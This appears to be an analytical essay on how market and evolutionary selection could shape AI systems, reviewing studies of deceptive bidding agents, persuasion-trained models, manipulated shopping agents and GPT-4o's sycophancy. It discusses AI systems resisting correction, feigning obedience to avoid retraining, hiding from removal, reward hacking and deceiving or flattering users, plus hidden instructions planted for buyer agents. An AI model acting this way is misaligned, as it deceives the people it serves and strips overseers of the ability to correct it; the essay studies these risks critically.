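A design can also survive bad copying if it still works after changes. Biologists picture fitness as a hill, with the best version of a design at the top. A narrow hill represents a fragile design, which works very well but fails after a small change, while a broad hill represents a robust one. When robust types beat fitter but fragile ones, as described earlier, biologists call it survival of the flattest.

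Harris works out a version in which copying randomly changes d traits at once. The population on a hill grows each generation by a factor of

height × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where ν is the square of the typical change divided by the square of the hill's width. With two traits, a fragile design of height 4 and width 1 and a robust design of height 2.4 and width 4 would grow as follows.

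| Typical change in copying | Fragile design | Robust design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.62 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.87 |

The fragile design wins when copying is accurate and loses otherwise. The virus experiments mentioned earlier, published by Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues in 2007, support this prediction.

Something similar might happen among open-weight models, which thousands of users compress, merge and fine-tune without knowing exactly what each change will do. A model that stays useful through these changes could have more descendants than a better model that often breaks. The theory fits deliberate design less well because it assumes undirected changes, which Harris warns is inappropriate for AI systems that design their successors. Since a robust design tolerates changes instead of preventing them, selection for robustness could also favour models that people can easily modify over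 models that resist correction.

### Keeping a design and keeping a goal

Locking, in Harris's result, concerns the faithful copying of a program. A program's design can stay the same while its goal changes, or the reverse, so the result does not show that selection favours AI systems that keep their goals.

| | Same goal | Different goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Same design** | An exact copy with the same instructions | The same weights with a new system prompt |
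| **New design** | A successor built from scratch to continue its parent's project | A retrained model for a different market |

A locked copy inherits everything about its parent, including any willingness to accept correction. If the fittest agent is one that stops when its owner tells it to, locking will fill the population with agents that stop. But an agent determined to achieve a goal might have good reason to replace itself with a completely different program that could pursue the goal better.

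Keeping a goal can also reduce fitness. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages in an environment that is in one of two states each generation, where only agents that took the right action for that state reproduce. If the first state occurs with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its agents take the action that suits it. With any other share, f, the lineage loses

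p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

from its logarithmic growth per generation.

Suppose p is 70%, but an AI system tests its successors against a mistaken target of 90%. Their test results improve steadily as they approach the target, but once there, the lineage grows about 14% less per generation than a perfectly adapted one. A rival lineage that stayed at 60% would grow only 2% less. If the first lineage tried more variants each generation, it would just reach the wrong target sooner.

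Selection on real results would eventually remove a lineage like this, though Lo and Zhao warn that the process could be slow. But if people used the same mistaken test to allocate computing power, selection would favour the lineage for keeping its goal.

### Hendrycks and the dog breeders

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, which promote their own survival and influence with little regard for people. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and nobody will notice. Companies will gradually stop checking their agents' work because checking is slow. Agents that persuade their overseers not to switch them off, or that become essential to power grids or financial systems, will then outlast others.

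If Hendrycks is right, selection favours self-preservation but not stable goals. Hendrycks expects the systems least constrained by their programmers to improve fastest and to drift furthest from what they intended. Agents would keep the tendency to preserve themselves, while their other goals changed to whatever helped them survive. An agent that kept its original purpose could lose to one that abandoned it.

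Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding by humans, but draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness.

Markets can also select for safety. Boudry and Friederich's main example is aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

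The comparison works best where the customer suffers from the fault. Passengers have good reason to avoid an airline whose planes crash. A company whose agent quietly breaks the law may profit while other people are harmed, so its purchases won't discourage such behaviour. But an agent that resists correction harms its owner, who can't update it, redirect it or rely on it to stop. Buyers and developers are therefore likely to select strongly against open resistance to correction, even if they tolerate other bad behaviour.

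An agent that understood how people were selecting AI systems could resist covertly by acting obediently to avoid being retrained. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the agent is already selfish, so it can't explain how selfishness began. A Darwinian explanation would need each generation to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and correcting it.

The objection to Hendrycks's argument is fair, but Omohundro's argument could supply the missing first step. If planning alone gives an agent a reason to protect its goals, selection for obedient behaviour could favour agents that hide that they are protecting them. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave instrumental convergence aside, and point out that a catastrophe caused this way need not be Darwinian, though it would be just as bad.

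### Can people control what they breed?

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication is a good guide to AI. Farmers bred animals and crops for traits such as fur colour, milk or the size of a corn stalk, none of which made them harder to control. People select AI for cognitive ability, which could erase the cognitive advantage that keeps humans in charge. Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't create a desire to escape. That may be so, but greater ability would make an escape more likely to succeed if the desire arose some other way.

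In their published reply, Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If a million copies each do one task a day, they will cause about ten disasters a day.

Boudry answers that breeders selected animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Boudry and Friederich had already conceded that this sometimes went wrong, as when farmers bred potatoes that turned out to be poisonous. But an AI model's faults can spread much faster than a potato's, because its copies are identical and a popular model may be running everywhere within days.

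Müller and colleagues also believe that useful AI systems tend to be less controllable. An agent that asks permission before every action is easy to control but slow, so a customer in a hurry may choose one that doesn't ask. Customers would then have fewer chances to correct the agent, even though none of them wanted one that resists correction.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen if AI systems began to spread without human control. Müller and colleagues liken removing these systems to treating an infection with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but favour resistant ones. Suppose there are a million ordinary copies and 100 that are better at hiding, and each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the better-hidden ones. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and a dozen better-hidden ones remain, so the better-hidden copies have gone from 0.01%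 of the population to more than 90%. If people stop there, the population will grow back from the copies that are hardest to find.

Boudry accepts that escaped AI systems would be hard to eliminate completely but expects an arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses. Parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and people would have obedient AI systems to help them. The precedents of viruses and parasites are only moderately reassuring. Most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, as Boudry and Friederich point out, so they are a poor model of an evolving population.

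Müller and colleagues argue that when one possible outcome is the collapse of society, governments should act before the evidence is conclusive. Boudry replies that this kind of precaution has done great harm elsewhere, for example by delaying nuclear power and prolonging the use of fossil fuels.

### Where the two sides agree

The two sides are closer in practice than their argument suggests. Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, according to an article on the website Stuff. They want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would probably come to resist being reprogrammed and switched off if they competed for survival over many generations without human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating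 agents.

The two sides still disagree, mainly about how close that situation is. Both agree that the unauthorised self-copying in the experiments mentioned earlier did not evolve. Rana and Singh suggest that, whichever side is right, developers should keep records of each agent's lineage, make every version revocable, and test whether agents still accept being shut down in conditions unlike those in training.

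### AI systems that depend on people

AI systems might spread partly by themselves but still need people when something goes wrong. Lo and Zhao model this case with lineages in which some copies spend part of their resources helping people, while the others spend everything on reproducing. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times. But copies in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they tend to fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that were helpful.

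A simplified example shows how this can favour helping. Suppose in four years out of five, helpful copies multiply by 1.5 and self-directed ones by 2. In the fifth year all copies fail, and only those that someone restores survive. The table shows the long-run annual growth factor for each type of lineage.

| Share restored after a failure | All helpful | All self-directed | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
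| 60% of helpful copies, 5% of self-directed | 1.25 | 0.96 | 73% helpful |
| 30% of both, because people can't tell them apart | 1.09 | 1.37 | None helpful |
| 60% of helpful copies, 50% of self-directed, which mostly restore themselves | 1.25 | 1.52 | None helpful |

Selection favours helpfulness only in the first row, where people can identify helpful systems and unhelpful ones can't manage without people. Both conditions may weaken over time. AI systems can get better at restoring themselves, and a growing number of copies may have to share a limited amount of human help. People may also stop checking which systems deserve to be restored, because checking takes effort and they benefit even if they leave it to others.

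Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough for people to thrive. But AI systems' dependence on people still offers some protection. In the model, systems that can't restore themselves never drive the human population to zero, because they decline when the population does.

Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which people restrict systems they judge to be self-directed. Weak penalties don't change behaviour, but very strong ones can make evading control more profitable than complying. If people later lift the restrictions, any resulting helpfulness gradually disappears unless they keep rewarding it in some other way.

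## Does selection reward usefulness or the appearance of it?

People can select for helpful AI systems only if they can tell which ones are helpful. An agent can win customers by doing better work, or by making the same work look better. Lying can make it look better, but so can flattery, confidence and a good position on a web page.

Suppose a judge scores each agent's work as q + a, where q is its real quality and a is everything that makes it look better than it is. Suppose also that an agent's fitness is proportional to this score. If q and a are uncorrelated, the Price equation implies that selection raises each in proportion to its variance among the competitors. If real quality has a variance of 1 and appearance has a variance of 4, four-fifths of the rise in the average score will come from appearance. Appearance therefore matters most when competing agents do the job about equally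 well.

### Capability plus deception

Harris works out where such a process could end. In this model, an AI system's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving the people who allocate computing power:

f = f_C + f_D

Harris assumes that a system can combine any level of capability with any level of deception, and that deceptive systems are as likely as honest ones to design capable successors. If fitness has an upper limit and the locking condition described earlier holds, the population's average fitness approaches the highest reachable total. Because that total is the highest f_C plus the highest f_D, the averages of both must approach their maximums.

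Suppose capability can add up to 10 points to a lineage's fitness and deception up to 3. A fully capable, honest lineage has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable, fully deceptive one has 13. The honest lineage shrinks by about 23% relative to its rival each generation, even though capability adds more than three times as much to fitness as deception does.

In Harris's model, people at least get the most capable systems along with the most deceptive ones. This may be too optimistic, because effort spent on one often isn't available for the other. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of effort, and each unit adds 1 to fitness if spent on capability and 1.2 if spent on deception. The developer then produces the fittest agent by spending all the effort on deception. If better checking lowers the return on deception to 0.8, the developer does best by spending it all on capability. A small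 improvement in checking can therefore greatly change which agents are selected.

### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on how well AI systems perform a well-defined computational task, instead of on human judgement. Deceiving people would then not help a system reproduce. Harris accepts that systems could still reward hack, getting a high score without doing what the test was supposed to measure.

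That is a serious limitation. The price of tokens in the arithmetic market was an objective criterion, but accuracy still collapsed. In the OpenAI evaluation described earlier, many agents tried to game the grading system.

Automatic tests have advantages over human judges. Developers can keep the questions secret, rerun a test with small changes and compare its scores with results from real use. But somebody still has to decide what to measure, and a program can't easily check whether advice was wise or a report was fair. Automatic tests are therefore most useful for work such as programming and mathematics, and much less useful where appearances are most likely to mislead.

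### Agents that bid for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could build it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, and the other needed only 10 days but charged at least $6,500, so neither could honestly promise what the client wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, which was given information about the bidders' real abilities and counted their false claims.

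After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. The table shows results for bidders whose original instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Bidder | Contracts won, before and after | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
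| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |

The models were already deceiving before any rewriting, when 84–94% of sessions contained at least one false claim, so competition did not teach them to do it. The increases in contracts won are also hard to interpret. In the tests that produced the earlier figures, each bidder sent a single message and the client was instructed to choose one of the two bidders, yet their win rates add up to at most 12%. With one message per session, the share of sessions with a false claim should also equal the share of messages with one, but for Qwen the paper gives 88% and 52%, respectively.

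In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues advised some bidders to deceive and others to be honest when they rewrote their instructions. Kimi won 90% of its contracts after the advice to deceive, and Gemini won all of its contracts after the advice to be honest. However, about 40% of messages from bidders advised to be honest still contained false claims. Among these bidders, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without advice. Their other instructions still allowed deception, so the test did not compare honest bidders with dishonest ones.

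Deceptive strategies also worked better in new scenarios. In the nine tested, Gemini's and Qwen's deceptive strategies won every contract, while Qwen's supposedly honest one won about two-thirds. This makes sense, because a bidder can promise any client what they want, whereas a real strength suits only some clients.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. Testing this would require a population in which successful bidders leave more copies, but in this experiment each bidder only revised its own instructions once. It is better evidence that a client who can't check anything will choose whoever promises the most. A human client might have done no better, since experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96% of the time.

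### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed models' weights instead of their instructions. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to be truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version and, in one of their two methods, on the simulated people's reasons. GPT-4o checked the new messages for false or harmful content.

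This is training rather than selection among finished models, but a company that kept whichever model sold the most would reward the same qualities. The table gives results for the method that included the audience's reasons.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
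| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the paper's best-known figures exaggerate the effect. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although in the detailed results these come from different training methods.

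Deception can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. After training, only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product. Even if each of these won a sale it would otherwise have lost, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain probably came from a more persuasive style, unless GPT-4o missed many false claims.

The effect also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, but election disinformation did not increase on average.

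Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they never received the products, so they couldn't check whether the descriptions were accurate. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

### When the buyer is an AI agent

As people let agents shop for them, sellers will have to impress those agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and others represented the businesses. With every model tested, the first proposal to arrive won 60–100% of the time, while the third usually had almost no chance.

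A seller would therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its offer. Small models usually answer faster than models that reason at length, so buyers like these could favour less capable sellers. It isn't clear how much this bias towards the first proposal hurt customers, though. In a related test of whether agents favoured businesses near the top of a list, the businesses were identical, and if the proposals were identical too, taking the first one did no harm.

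Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, then accepted poor offers that arrived early.

More capable buyers better resisted outright manipulation. The researchers had some businesses advertise fake awards, invent reviews, spread fear about competitors or hide instructions to the buyer in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often paid the manipulative businesses. GPT-4o was also the client in the bidding experiment, so a stronger model might have been harder to fool there, at least when a bidder's claims were implausible.

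In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested three models in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and labels at random to measure the effect of each. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the best position made it about five times as likely to sell. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

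The agents did respond to signs of quality and value, favoring products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. They were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are. The shop's "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly.

Sellers can make a product look better to these agents without lying. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite one product's description in each category, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of cases, once by 23.6 percentage points, although the product hadn't changed. Such advantages may not last, since one update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Sellers may therefore have to keep adapting their listings to new models, even if customers gain nothing from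 it.

### Flattery and attachment

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, making it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other training signals. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users who tried it alongside the old version rated it well, and the company released it. OpenAI was acting as a breeder, selecting for what users liked in the moment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused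 too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Selecting for long-term satisfaction can also favor something other than capability. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the more capable GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the old model as a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, so people's attachment kept a less capable model in use.

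Attachment to a model can be reasonable. Someone who wants company or help with a story may prefer a warm model to one that is better at mathematics, and a benchmark score won't measure what that person is paying for. But a model can also earn attachment by agreeing with people when they are wrong, and a company that looks only at how many users return can't tell whether the model is helping them or flattering them.

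### Repeat custom and reputation

In the bidding, audience and shopping experiments, the judges never found out whether they had chosen well, whereas real customers who are disappointed can leave. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out long-term reputation, and Bansal and colleagues note that their agents did not learn from past purchases.

Suppose an honest agent wins 20% of the customers it approaches, and each customer has an 80% chance of returning after each job. A deceptive agent wins 50% of customers, but each has only a 40% chance of returning. The average number of jobs per customer approached is the chance of winning a customer divided by the chance of losing them after each job. That gives 0.20/0.20 = 1 for the honest agent and 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 for the deceptive one, so the honest agent gets more work. If the deceptive agent's customers were slower to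 notice the deception and returned 60% of the time, it would average 1.25 jobs and get more work than the honest agent.

How quickly customers notice a fault depends on the work. They notice at once when a program crashes, but a missing clause in a contract may not cause problems for years. Economists use the term credence goods for services whose quality customers can't judge even afterwards, such as some medical and legal advice. Repeat business does little to protect buyers of these services, and it may encourage flattery, because flattered customers have a reason to come back.

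Reputation lets buyers learn from each other's experience. In the mock shop, an extra 0.1 stars would let a seller charge about a quarter to two-thirds more without losing sales, depending on the model. This gives sellers a strong incentive to satisfy customers, but also to fake reviews. Reputation is also less effective if a seller can relaunch a badly reviewed agent under a new name. Large AI companies can't easily do this, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its update suggests that public complaints can influence them.

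### Checking and liability

Buyers can also check the work themselves. Suppose a job pays $1.50. An honest agent spends $1 on doing it, while a dishonest one spends 10 cents on something that looks the same. If the buyer checks a share v of all jobs and refuses to pay for fakes, the dishonest agent earns

1.50(1 − v) − 0.10

per job on average. This is less than the honest agent's 50 cents only if the buyer checks more than 60% of jobs. If the dishonest agent also has to pay a $10 penalty for each fake that the buyer finds, checking 8% is enough. With checks that cost 50 cents each, the penalty reduces the buyer's spending on them from 30 cents a job to 4 cents.

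This protection can weaken once it has made fakes rare. Most checks then find nothing, so buyers are tempted to stop paying for them, and faking becomes profitable again.

Penalties also require somebody to enforce them. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and El and Zou think the invented silicone could break that law. But they point out that the public usually bears the harm unless a company is found legally liable. AI developers can step in earlier. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, OpenAI's system blocked it, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.
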